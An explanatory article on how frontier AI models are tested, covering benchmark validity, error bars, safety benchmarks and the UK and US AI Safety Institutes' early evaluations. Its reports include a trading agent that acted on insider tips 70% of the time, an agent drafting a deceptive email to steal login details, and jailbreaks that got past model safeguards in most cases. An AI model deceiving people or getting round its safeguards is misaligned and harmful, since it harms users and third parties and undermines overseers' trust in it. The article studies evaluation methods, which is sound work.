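# Designing evaluation suites for frontier AI models before testing norms exist

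## What an evaluation suite is, and why frontier AI had none to inherit

An evaluation suite is a set of tests, with scoring rules and instructions for running them, chosen to answer a question about an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A model, such as GPT-4, is the trained program at the core of an AI product, such as a chatbot. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. From 2023 onwards, governments and AI developers had to test frontier models for safety, often before release, but they had no agreed tests, thresholds or methods. The UK's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, said in 2024 that there were almost no standards.

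Most suites consist largely of benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks paired with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, and a model earns a point when its answer exactly matches the correct one. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide such a test into a phenomenon (here, multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the score. The phenomenon, also called the construct, is the ability, behaviour or risk that the test is meant to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its construct and not something else. If a model lost points on GSM8K for writing "12 apples" where the scoring rule expected "12", the score would partly measure formatting.

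Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes a real failure of validity. The company, which develops the Claude models, tested its models for social stereotypes with the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), on which a bias score of 0 means no bias. Some of the models scored 0, which pleased the staff. Then a colleague who had helped create BBQ asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out that they were not.

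Saturation and contamination can also spoil a test that once worked. A test is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them, as when five models all get 97% or 98% on a spelling test. It is contaminated when test items appeared in a model's training data, so the model may be recalling the answers. Anthropic compared contamination to students seeing the questions before the exam, and thought it was most likely with popular tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 57 subjects from mathematics to law.

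A testing norm is an agreed way to choose, run, score or report a test. It can be an informal habit, such as printing a margin of error beside a result, or a formal regulation.

### What a crash test has

Car safety has formal norms, set in the United States by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* (2016) states its requirements in terms of the forces and accelerations measured on dummies in test crashes. One option for cars built between January 1972 and August 1973 describes the test almost step by step. The car runs straight into a fixed barrier at any speed up to 30 miles per hour, with belted dummies in the outer front seats, and no load-bearing part of a seat belt or its anchorage may separate completely.

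NHTSA's laboratory manual *TP-208 Occupant Crash Protection* has appendices on how to position the dummies, and its revision log has dated entries from 1981 on. The agency also tests its own instruments. One side-impact test for NHTSA, in which a barrier moving at 52.96 km/h struck a stationary 2020 Hyundai Santa Fe, was run to find out whether a newer dummy could replace the one in use.

All this precision rests on a known use (people sit in cars and drive them on roads), known ways of failing and an agreed pass mark. None of these came quickly. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) recount that the car industry first focused on drivers' errors and responded with driver education, licences and laws against drunk driving. Accidents kept rising, and attention moved to the "crashworthiness" of the car itself, for which the manufacturer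 was responsible. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act followed in 1966. European rules later expanded the idea of a safe car to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists.

A general-purpose model has no known use in this sense. The same model is meant to draft contracts, write software and answer questions about a rash. Weidinger and colleagues argue that this open-endedness makes precise targets hard to define and leaves testers with vague ones such as "general intelligence". By 2025, invented legal references and unhealthy emotional reliance had made the news, but nobody could say that the list of failures was complete. Failures are also hard to reproduce, since the same input can lead to different outputs. There was no agreed pass mark for the share of bad answers, and no agreed set of questions to ask.

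Drugs are perhaps a fairer comparison than cars. Doctors prescribe them for purposes that the makers never tested, and some side effects surface only once many people take them. Regulators therefore require staged trials before a drug is sold and collect reports of adverse events afterwards. Under a similar system for AI, testers would run an evaluation suite before release and someone would collect reports of problems afterwards. In 2023, AI had no settled form of either.

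### From a safety question to a result

Suppose a company wants to offer a model as a cooking assistant, and somebody asks whether it is safe for people with a peanut allergy. It takes eight steps to get from that question to a result that could settle a decision.

The harm here is easy to name, since a person with a peanut allergy who eats peanut falls ill. Harms are much harder to name for a model that isn't built for a particular use. In 2023, testers of general-purpose models had no agreed list of harms they had to cover and no agreed way to rank them.

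The threat model comes next. It describes, step by step, how the harm could occur and what the AI model would contribute. In this case, a user mentions the allergy at the start of a conversation. Ten messages later she asks what she could use in place of almond paste, the assistant suggests something made with peanuts, and she eats it without checking the label. Writing this down helps locate the danger, because the assistant may correctly identify foods that contain peanut and still lose track of the allergy over a long conversation. Anthropic was at that time working out threat models for national-security risks with outside specialists, who then probed its models for harmful outputs, which is called red teaming. Anthropic described red teaming as "more art than science" and said that the process had no standard form.

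The construct, which follows from the threat model, is the ability to keep a named allergen out of cooking advice, including late in a conversation. This differs from both general knowledge of food and mere caution. An assistant that refused to give any recipe would never cause an allergic reaction, but it would be useless, and counting its refusals as success would repeat the BBQ mistake. Definitions of this kind were often missing or disputed. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. "Harmlessness" was a typical example.

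Then somebody has to write the tasks, say 100 requests for recipes and substitutions. These are a small sample of the possible requests, so it matters how they are chosen. Copying them from an allergy leaflet would be quick, but a leaflet lists the well-known sources of peanut, and the obscure ones are more dangerous. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks took their items solely from datasets that were easy to get. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score is little evidence of how a model handles large ones.

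A scoring program that fails any recipe containing the word "peanut" will miss satay sauce. A human judge would catch it, and a second model acting as judge might too, but the tester then needs to know how much the judges agree beyond chance. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, and found that 26 reported no figure for this agreement. He hand-picked the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the count does not give a rate for the whole field. He also cites a study of ten agent benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

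Elicitation is the prompting, tools and tuning that a tester uses to make a model show what it can do. The cooking assistant should be tested with the elicitation its customers will get, because the question is how it performs in ordinary use. A test for a dangerous ability needs far more, because the worry is what a determined person could extract, and a half-hearted attempt gives false reassurance. In 2023 it was still unsettled how hard testers should try, and even trivial choices changed the results. Anthropic reported that relabelling the options of a multiple-choice question from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could change accuracy on MMLU by about 5%. It also reported that laboratories ran MMLU in different ways. After an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, audited its models for dangerous abilities, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors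 find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach.

A baseline is how well people, older models or ordinary tools do on the same task. If the assistant gets 3 requests in 100 wrong and a cook with a search engine gets 8 wrong, the assistant may well make kitchens safer, but not if the cook gets none wrong. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 32.4% included a comparison with people. Professional chefs and the parents of allergic children would give different baselines, and evaluators had no rule for whom to recruit.

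The last step is to set a threshold, the result that triggers an action such as holding back the release. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) observe in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that frontier developers tied their deployment decisions to internal capability thresholds, citing policies that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024, in which each company chose its own thresholds.

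### The error in a score

Suppose now that the assistant handles 60 of the 100 requests correctly. This would be a dreadful assistant, but the number keeps the arithmetic easy to follow. Another 100 requests of the same kind would have produced a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual measure of that variation for answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard error:

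SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 60% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = √0.0024, which is about 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, so here it runs from roughly 50% to 70%.

A rival assistant scores 66%, with a standard error of about 4.7 points. The standard error of the difference between the two assistants combines both errors and is √(4.9² + 4.7²), or about 6.8 points. The six-point lead therefore has a 95% interval from about −7 to +19. Zero is well inside that interval, so the two assistants may be equally good. If each assistant answered a separate set of questions, each set would need about 500 questions for the 95% interval around a six-point gap to just exclude zero.

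To reduce the number of questions needed, Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference question by question. This works because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 6.8 points to 4.8. The lead would then be statistically significant with about 250 questions, but still not with 100.

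The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If the 100 requests were ten dishes, each phrased ten ways, and the assistant always got all ten phrasings of a dish right or all ten wrong, the test would contain only ten independent observations, and the standard error would be 15.5 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error for Anthropic's models was about three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

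Small tests also make the usual error estimates unreliable. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of evaluations in which they knew the true score, and found that with 100 questions the usual "95%" intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when the score is 0% or 100%. An assistant that makes no mistakes in 100 requests gets a standard error of zero, as though its safety were certain. Under the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, no failures in 100 requests is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3.7%, which is high for someone with a severe allergy.

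All of this is elementary statistics, but little of it had reached AI testing. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. As late as July 2026, *evalci* (2026), a paper that introduces a software library for such calculations, described the literature as largely reporting scores without error bars. Standard errors also measure only the variation that comes from sampling questions, so a test can produce a precise score and still measure the wrong construct.

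### Many benchmarks and no norm

Many safety benchmarks existed by then. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review that first appeared in January 2026, examined 210 of them. Yu and colleagues searched the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, as well as preprints, for papers with the word "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" or "adversarial" in the title or abstract. They kept the English-language papers that introduced a safety benchmark and coded them in batches until new batches stopped revealing new patterns. This happened after 160 papers, and they continued to 210 to make sure. The papers are not a random sample of the field, so the percentages describe only these 210, and Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

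Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks (38%) explicitly base their definitions or measures on an established framework, an outside regulation or a social standard. And 143 (68%) rely on isolated exchanges of one prompt and one reply, which could not catch a cooking assistant that forgets an allergy after ten messages. The choice of risks is also narrow, with 170 benchmarks testing for predefined dangers by predetermined methods and two exploring dangers that nobody had foreseen.

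In 166 cases (79%) the main or only result is a pass or failure rate, which gives every failure equal weight. Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It refused 81% of benchmark prompts seeking sexual content and 85% of those about violence and extremism, so the two risks look similar. But sexual requests were far more common in WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with chatbots. Multiplying each failure rate by how often such requests occur gives roughly 11.5 unrefused requests per thousand for sexual content and 1.2 for violence and extremism, a difference that a threshold on the refusal rate alone would miss. They concede that WildChat is not a representative sample of users, but only a large bias could account for a tenfold difference.

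Bias and privacy each have many sides, so no single test will capture either one fully. But users need to understand how the tests relate to one another, and the 210 benchmarks mostly lack any clear relation. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests with the same label ranked the models in the same order. They broadly did for abilities such as reasoning. For safety labels such as refusal and bias, the agreement was often weak, and in many pairs it was close to zero or negative. Benchmarks that shared a scoring format resembled each other more than benchmarks that shared a concept. Desai and colleagues note that weak agreement may reflect a many-sided concept and need not mean the benchmarks were badly made. Either way, the verdict on a model's "bias" depends on which bias test the tester picked,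 which is a problem for anyone who has to decide about a release.

A benchmark's popularity is not enough reason to pick it either. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model, and in that limited sense it has become a norm. Yet Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings by BBQ accuracy match their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. This may be because a model can get BBQ items wrong through either prejudice or poor reasoning. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the text does not give enough information to tell.

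Many thousands of questions can also leave large gaps. Caban cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the model capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. The tendency to hallucinate, or present false or unsupported statements as fact, accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage. Evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development had no coverage.

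Dave and colleagues describe benchmarks as coordination devices because a lasting one defines what counts as progress, and researchers organise their work around it. This influence explains why people mistake a famous benchmark for a standard. Dave and colleagues also point out that mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting support the measurements in clinical trials and aviation. A benchmark paper supplies a dataset and a metric, but it cannot by itself make anyone run the test the same way, publish a bad result or act on one.

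### The 2024 call for a "science of evals"

Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the most direct early statement of the problem in a 2024 post calling for a "science of evals" (short for evaluations). Apollo argued that companies had already tied safety decisions to test results and that laws might do the same. It warned that a company that stood to lose a great deal of money by not releasing a model might fight the decision in court, and that the evaluations of the time would not hold up there.

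The post sorted fields into three stages, using aviation as its example. In a nascent field, like flying in the early twentieth century, people explore and define basic terms and have few or no agreed practices. In a maturing one, like aviation from about 1920 to 1950, the parties agree informally on norms that are not yet firm enough for comprehensive law. A mature field, like aviation after about 1960, has formal standards and statistical confidence estimates, and everyone knows what follows from a given result. Apollo Research thought that work on fairness and bias had matured somewhat, but that tests for dangerous capabilities were at a very early stage.

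A model's measured ability can depend heavily on how it is prompted. One 2023 study found that small changes in a prompt's formatting could move a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. When Google released Gemini Ultra, the model beat GPT-4 on MMLU with one prompting technique and lost to it with another. Days later, Microsoft published a third technique that narrowly put GPT-4 back in the lead. If the prompt could change how two leading models ranked on a well-known test, a finding that a model lacked a dangerous ability could hardly be secure.

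Apollo Research, which did not claim to have a solution, asked governments and large laboratories to fund research on whether a test measures the right quantity and how far one can trust the result. It also suggested borrowing from sciences with stricter standards, such as physics, which sets demanding thresholds for announcing a discovery.

Readers of the post raised objections that still matter. One was that sensitivity to prompts would largely vanish if testers fine-tuned the model by training it briefly on examples of the task. The reply was that ordinary users often cannot fine-tune a model, and that nobody had yet shown that testers could rely on fine-tuning to have this effect. Another reader thought that policy needed only demonstrations, because people would act once they saw a model do something dangerous. That works when the model does the dangerous thing during a test, but it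 doesn't help testers interpret a negative result, which is what a decision to release depends on.

The most fundamental objection concerns the comparison with aviation. An aircraft maker has to show that a plane can safely fly a given distance, and can do so by flying it that far. Someone testing a model for a dangerous ability wants to show that the model lacks it, but failed attempts are never quite enough, because a better prompt or tool may turn up the next month.

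## The UK AI Safety Institute's first suite, 2023 to 2024

The UK government began to build tests before anyone had settled these questions. In June 2023 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had only one frontier AI researcher among about 1,500 civil servants. By September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a new unit inside the department, had hired a small research team and partnered with organisations such as the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits. The Taskforce argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

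On 1 and 2 November 2023 the UK government hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Its statement from the second day, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as backing joint work on testing new models before and after release. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and its first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, some of which were due in 2024. By early February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and more than 20 partner organisations, according to *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), Hogarth's third progress report as chair. It had also begun testing models before their public release, known as pre-deployment testing.

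Four days later the AI Safety Institute (2024) published its approach. It had to choose the methods, risks and models itself because, in its words, there were "virtually no established standards of best practice" to follow.

### Four kinds of test

The institute planned to combine four techniques. The AI Safety Institute later explained that it spoke of "suites" because no single test was enough.

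The technique that needs the fewest resources is the automated question set, a benchmark of hundreds of questions that gives a broad but shallow picture of what a model can do. Red-teaming goes deeper because specialists spend time with the model and try to break its safeguards. These safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, are meant to stop harmful use. The specialists use scores from the question sets to help decide where to look.

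Neither technique shows how much a model would help a criminal who already has a search engine. The institute proposed human uplift studies to measure this. Some people attempt a task with the model, others attempt it with existing tools, and the difference in their results is the uplift. These studies are slow, and the tasks must resemble harmful ones without being harmful. But the results also help testers interpret quicker tests. For example, if novices began to benefit from models that scored 70% on a question set, testers could watch for that score in later models without repeating the whole study.

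The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives one such result (the institute had changed its name that February). People without expertise tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of about 54% with a model.

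The fourth technique, agent tests, checks whether a model can act on the knowledge that a question set detects. Software called a scaffold connects the model to tools, such as a web browser, and passes the results back to it. A computer can score many agent tasks, which costs less than having an expert score them.

### The choice of risks and models

The institute named four areas for testing: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. For misuse, it concentrated on chemical and biological capabilities and on cyberattacks. Societal impacts covered how models affect their users and society, including the tasks people use them for. For autonomous systems, the institute would test models that act online with little supervision and check whether they could copy themselves, deceive people or create more capable models.

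The first suite was narrower than the programme in the institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which also proposed tests for large-scale disinformation, privacy harms and effects on democracy. The institute said it chose its initial scope because the risks were significant and plausible, and because it had the necessary skill in-house or could get it from partners. The second reason is sensible for an organisation a few months old, but it means that a risk's absence from the suite was no evidence that the risk was small.

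The institute also could not test every model. It chose models based on how accessible they would be and how likely they were to have harmful capabilities, which it estimated from the amount of computation used to train them. Training computation is a convenient guide because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and the developer knows the figure before any testing. By October the institute had conceded that this method could miss other risky systems.

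### The first studies

The studies the institute described in February came largely from work for the Bletchley summit. The institute said the summit demonstrations were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field and were not robust evaluations.

For the cyber study, specialists at Trail of Bits divided an attack into stages and each stage into tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or extracting data. They scored language models on each task against experts. They concluded that existing models might make a novice more capable or faster at a limited number of tasks. In one task, a model produced a highly convincing fake persona for a simulated social network, and the institute thought that someone could produce thousands more with little effort.

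The scores relied on expert judgement. The study also had no baseline of people working without a model, which is a serious gap in a study about helping novices. A novice might have written an equally convincing persona unaided, in which case the model would add speed and volume but no new ability. The institute separately compared models with web search and found that the two often gave broadly the same information. Models were sometimes better at coaching and troubleshooting, but their frequent errors could also hold a novice back.

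The institute's researchers examined how a set of models had performed on 101 microbiology questions between 2021 and 2023. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. The institute gave no margin of error, but the Wilson intervals are about 2% to 11% for the lower figure and 50% to 69% for the higher one. These ranges are too far apart for chance in the selection of questions to explain the rise. The safety implications of the 60% are much less clear, because there was no score for human microbiologists to compare it with, and answering questions about microbes is very different from growing them.

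The researchers also tested career advice for bias. They invented teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities, and varied their sex and their parents' occupations, using occupation as a proxy for social class. The model played a friend who had got to know the teenager over time, and it recommended a career. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

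The institute chose career advice because bias there could cost the user money, a more concrete harm than a stereotype in a multiple-choice question. The test measured only what the model recommended, so it doesn't show whether a teenager would follow the advice or earn less as a result. The figures also come from one example. The institute wanted its later tests to reflect more realistic conversations.

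It also showed how early agents behaved. METR, a research organisation, instructed one to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a deceptive email, but it failed to finish setting up an email account to send it from. Apollo Research put a trading agent under pressure in a simulated company and gave it an insider tip, which it traded on 70% of the time. The institute cautioned that this single example could not show how likely such behaviour was in real use.

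### Five unnamed models

In May 2024 the institute published its first technical results, from tests it had run in April. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* covers five publicly available models under the names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Withholding the models' real names made the results easier to publish, but readers could not compare them with the developers' own claims.

The cyber tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The institute used 83 public challenges for high-school students, 12 for university students and 10 private ones written by its experts. The best models solved more than half of the high-school challenges but made little progress on the university ones. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded in any of three attempts, which is reasonable when the worry is a persistent attacker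 but raises the score. For example, a model with a one-in-three chance on each independent attempt would solve about 70% of challenges.

Models did about as well on the private challenges as on the public ones, and the institute took this as a sign that leaked solutions had not inflated the scores. With only ten private challenges, this is weak evidence, because a model that solved five could have a true success rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

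In chemistry and biology, the models answered more than 600 private questions in their own words. The human baseline was demanding because the experts had PhDs or relevant work experience, could search the web and had up to an hour per question. Most models performed about as well as the experts. Yellow gave incomplete answers more often, and Green was slightly weaker.

Another model did the grading. It accepted fewer than 1% of the previously unseen answers that human graders had rejected, but it was less reliable about partly correct answers. The institute measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two humans reached 0.8, while a human and the grading model reached only 0.52. The finding that models were roughly level with experts probably still holds, but small differences between models should not carry much weight.

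For the agent tests, the institute sorted tasks by how long a human software engineer would need. Purple and Blue completed between 20% and 40% of the tasks that would take under an hour, and Green completed less than 10%. None of the models that attempted the long tasks, which could take a person four to 20 hours, finished one. They made good initial plans but tested their work too little or failed to correct early mistakes.

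A failure like this can also come from the scaffold, so the institute checked its own scaffold on GAIA, a public test for AI assistants. It scored 25%, against 32% for the best scaffold then available. That was a respectable score, but someone with stronger tools might have got better results with the same models.

The safeguards tests gave the firmest result, because a better attack could only have made the safeguards look weaker. The institute asked four of the models harmful questions, first plainly and then with a jailbreak, a prompt that tries to get around the safeguards. Most models usually refused the plain questions, though Green complied with up to 28% of the private harmful questions. The jailbreaks were simple, and some only inserted the question into a fixed template, but with them every model complied at least once in five attempts on almost every question. To see whether a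 jailbreak also made the answers worse, the institute tried it on harmless questions about similar subjects and found no substantial loss of accuracy.

### What changed by October

The AI Safety Institute's post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) arranged the four techniques in three tiers. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If they suggest a worrying increase in ability, the institute spends another week or two on tailored elicitation, new attacks and some expert red-teaming. A large jump, or a concerning finding at the second tier, leads to full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks. The institute called this procedure its ideal end state and was still piloting the tiers.

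The procedure saves time, but it relies heavily on the least intensive tests. If a question set misses a dangerous ability, nobody runs the more intensive test that might have found it. The institute recognised this problem and listed as an open question how far results from one tier can substitute for results from the next.

The institute also began to write its plans before it had access to a model. Staff documented the methods, baselines and scoring, and even drafted the report, so they had less to improvise when a release was days away. They tuned their prompts on one set of tasks and scored the model on another, since using the same tasks for both would exaggerate the model's ability.

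In a larger change, the institute had begun to write threat models for harms such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and to design its tests around them. It said that without threat models, nobody could translate a test result into an assessment of risk. It eventually wanted to attach a set of tests to each capability threshold and define in advance which results would count as crossing it. It had not yet done so in October 2024, so the suite could show that a model had improved but not that it had become too dangerous to release.

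Some of what the institute needed had to come from developers. It asked for a version of each model without trained refusals, because a model that declines to answer may still be able to answer. It also wanted the ability to fine-tune models, technical discussions with the developer's staff, and more time. Testing an earlier, similar model was one way to gain time, but nobody knew how similar it had to be. The institute also could not say how close its elicitation came to what a determined user could achieve.

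### Testing a model and testing its uses

Three days before the May results came out, *Safety first?* (2024), from the British research organisation the Ada Lovelace Institute, challenged the whole approach. It argued that a model's safety depends on the product, the people who use it and the setting, so a test of GPT-4 gives very little information about the safety of an app that runs on GPT-4. A developer might also change the model or its safeguards after the test, and the public would then get a different version from the one the government had examined.

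In its founding paper, the AI Safety Institute ruled out declaring any system "safe", and its staff repeated in November 2024 that the tests were not "government safety certificates". Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) acknowledged that many of the risks would come from how people deploy a model rather than from the model itself.

The two institutes agreed about what a model test can show, but disagreed about whether it was enough to test models and leave the rest to others. The disclaimer adequately answers the charge that the government oversold its results, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for testing the products. For that, the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the AI Safety Institute to work with sector regulators, and wanted legal powers to demand access to models and block unsafe releases. The existing arrangement was voluntary, and according to press reports at the time, three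 of the four major developers had not provided the early access they were asked for. Access then improved, although the AI Safety Institute still had no power to stop a release. By November it had evaluated 16 models, some of them jointly with its US counterpart, and had worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

There is still a good case for testing models, because a dangerous ability in one model can reach every product built on it, and looking for it separately in each product would be wasteful. The case is strongest for misuse, where the attacker chooses the setting, but even there a capability is only part of the risk. Lukošiūtė (2025) points out in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that practical constraints may keep attackers from using a capability, and that the damage varies greatly between capabilities.

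The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from companies, universities and civil society for its fuller study, *Under the radar?* (2024). It judged evaluations most useful for exploring risks, less useful for investigating a particular model or company, and least ready to serve as a condition for release. It also suggested that governments keep some test details secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. The AI Safety Institute already did this, which made its work harder for outsiders to check.

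The objection is strongest for societal impacts, since a model's effect on a teenager's career depends on the app, the conversation and the teenager. When the institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* specified that the renamed institute would not focus on bias, the subject of the career-advice test. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. In a letter ten days after the renaming, the UK government (2025) replied to a parliamentary committee that others were dealing with bias.

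## US and UK tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release

Like the UK institute (UK AISI), the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) depended on developers for access to unreleased models. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, and grew out of a 2023 executive order. On 29 August 2024, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum of understanding with each company, under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. They would also research together how to measure models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. US AISI planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with UK AISI. According to UK AISI, the two institutes had agreed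 in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them.

The arrangement was voluntary. NIST linked it to commitments that leading developers had made to the Biden administration, and its announcement mentions no penalty for withholding a model and no power to delay a release.

### The tests and the scores

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released it. They published another on OpenAI's o1 in December, 13 days after its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both reports covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet report also covered safeguards.

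The institutes compared each new model with reference models that the public could already use: GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1-preview and the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December they added the upgraded Sonnet. If a new model does no better than its predecessors on a dangerous task, its release probably adds little risk of that kind.

Most of the tests were agent tests, in which the model worked in an isolated environment until it finished or reached its step limit.

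The table gives the main agent results. A cyber challenge counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. The software and reasoning scores are averages over single attempts. In MLAgentBench, the agent tries to improve a machine-learning program, and its score runs from 0% for the starting program to 100% for the best human result. The ± figures show one standard error, where the institutes reported it.

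| Test and institute | Upgraded Sonnet (November) | Best reference model | o1 (December) | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 public challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45.0% ± 8.0 | 35.0% ± 7.6 |
| Cyber, technical non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench (US) | 57.3% ± 7.3 | 46.2% ± 5.3 | 47.7% ± 4.0 | 48.7% ± 6.9 |
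| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In several comparisons, the upgraded Sonnet was only one task ahead of or behind the best reference model. On Cybench, which draws on professional-level hacking competitions, Sonnet solved 13 challenges and the best reference model solved 14. UK AISI's own set had 47 challenges, which experts had graded by the skill they required. Fourteen were at the apprentice level, which corresponds to one to three years of professional experience. Sonnet solved five of these (36%) and the best reference model solved four (29%).

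On Cybench, o1 solved every challenge that the upgraded Sonnet solved and four more, a ten-point lead. This is modest evidence that o1 was better, because if two equally good models differed on four challenges, all four would favour the same model one time in eight. If the models had attempted different challenges, the lead could easily be chance, since the two standard errors combine to about 11 points. Three of o1's successes were cryptography challenges that no reference model solved, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* names cryptography as the exception to a performance otherwise largely on par with the reference models. Even on these three, o1 was inconsistent, solving one in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in one.

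None of the models solved a Cybench challenge that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes. But o1 kept solving more challenges as the number of messages grew, past the point where the other models levelled off, so the 100-message limit may have lowered its score.

A malicious user could also step in when a model gets stuck, so UK AISI's experts simulated this by giving the upgraded Sonnet increasing amounts of help with three challenges it had failed. In one, they supplied the correct strategy and the outline of the code, but the model still could not write a working attack. In another, it worked out a correct plan but could not carry it out.

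### Biology, with and without tools

Only US AISI published biology results. It used 1,166 questions from five of the eight categories of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. LAB-Bench also provided a baseline from PhD-level experts. The upgraded Sonnet scored well below the experts on laboratory protocols, cloning and scientific figures. It matched them on tables and scored slightly higher on DNA and protein sequences.

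The human experts had been able to use software for the sequence questions, so US AISI gave the models a programming environment with standard biology packages. With these tools, Sonnet's score rose significantly, from below the experts' score to above it.

o1 came out below the experts in every category except tables, where it was about level. But when US AISI and UK AISI took its most frequent answer from 20 attempts, it also matched them on the 33 cloning questions. The testers then rewrote 200 sequence questions so that the models had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the options had been helping. Some of the new errors were tiny, however, such as a length of 380 where the answer key had 379.

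US AISI remained unsure what these results meant for real-world risk. It wanted uplift studies in real laboratories, because a multiple-choice test is most informative when a model does badly.

### Safeguards

US AISI tried publicly known jailbreaks on the upgraded Sonnet, and UK AISI tried both public and private ones. Both found that jailbreaks could get past the built-in safeguards, and US AISI reported that they did so in most cases. UK AISI also found that an attack it had developed for the June version still worked unchanged. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls the findings consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. It adds that developers have other ways to prevent misuse, so the result could not establish how risky the model was.

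The o1 report included no such tests. The institutes received a version of o1 that lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public release.

### The same model with different scores

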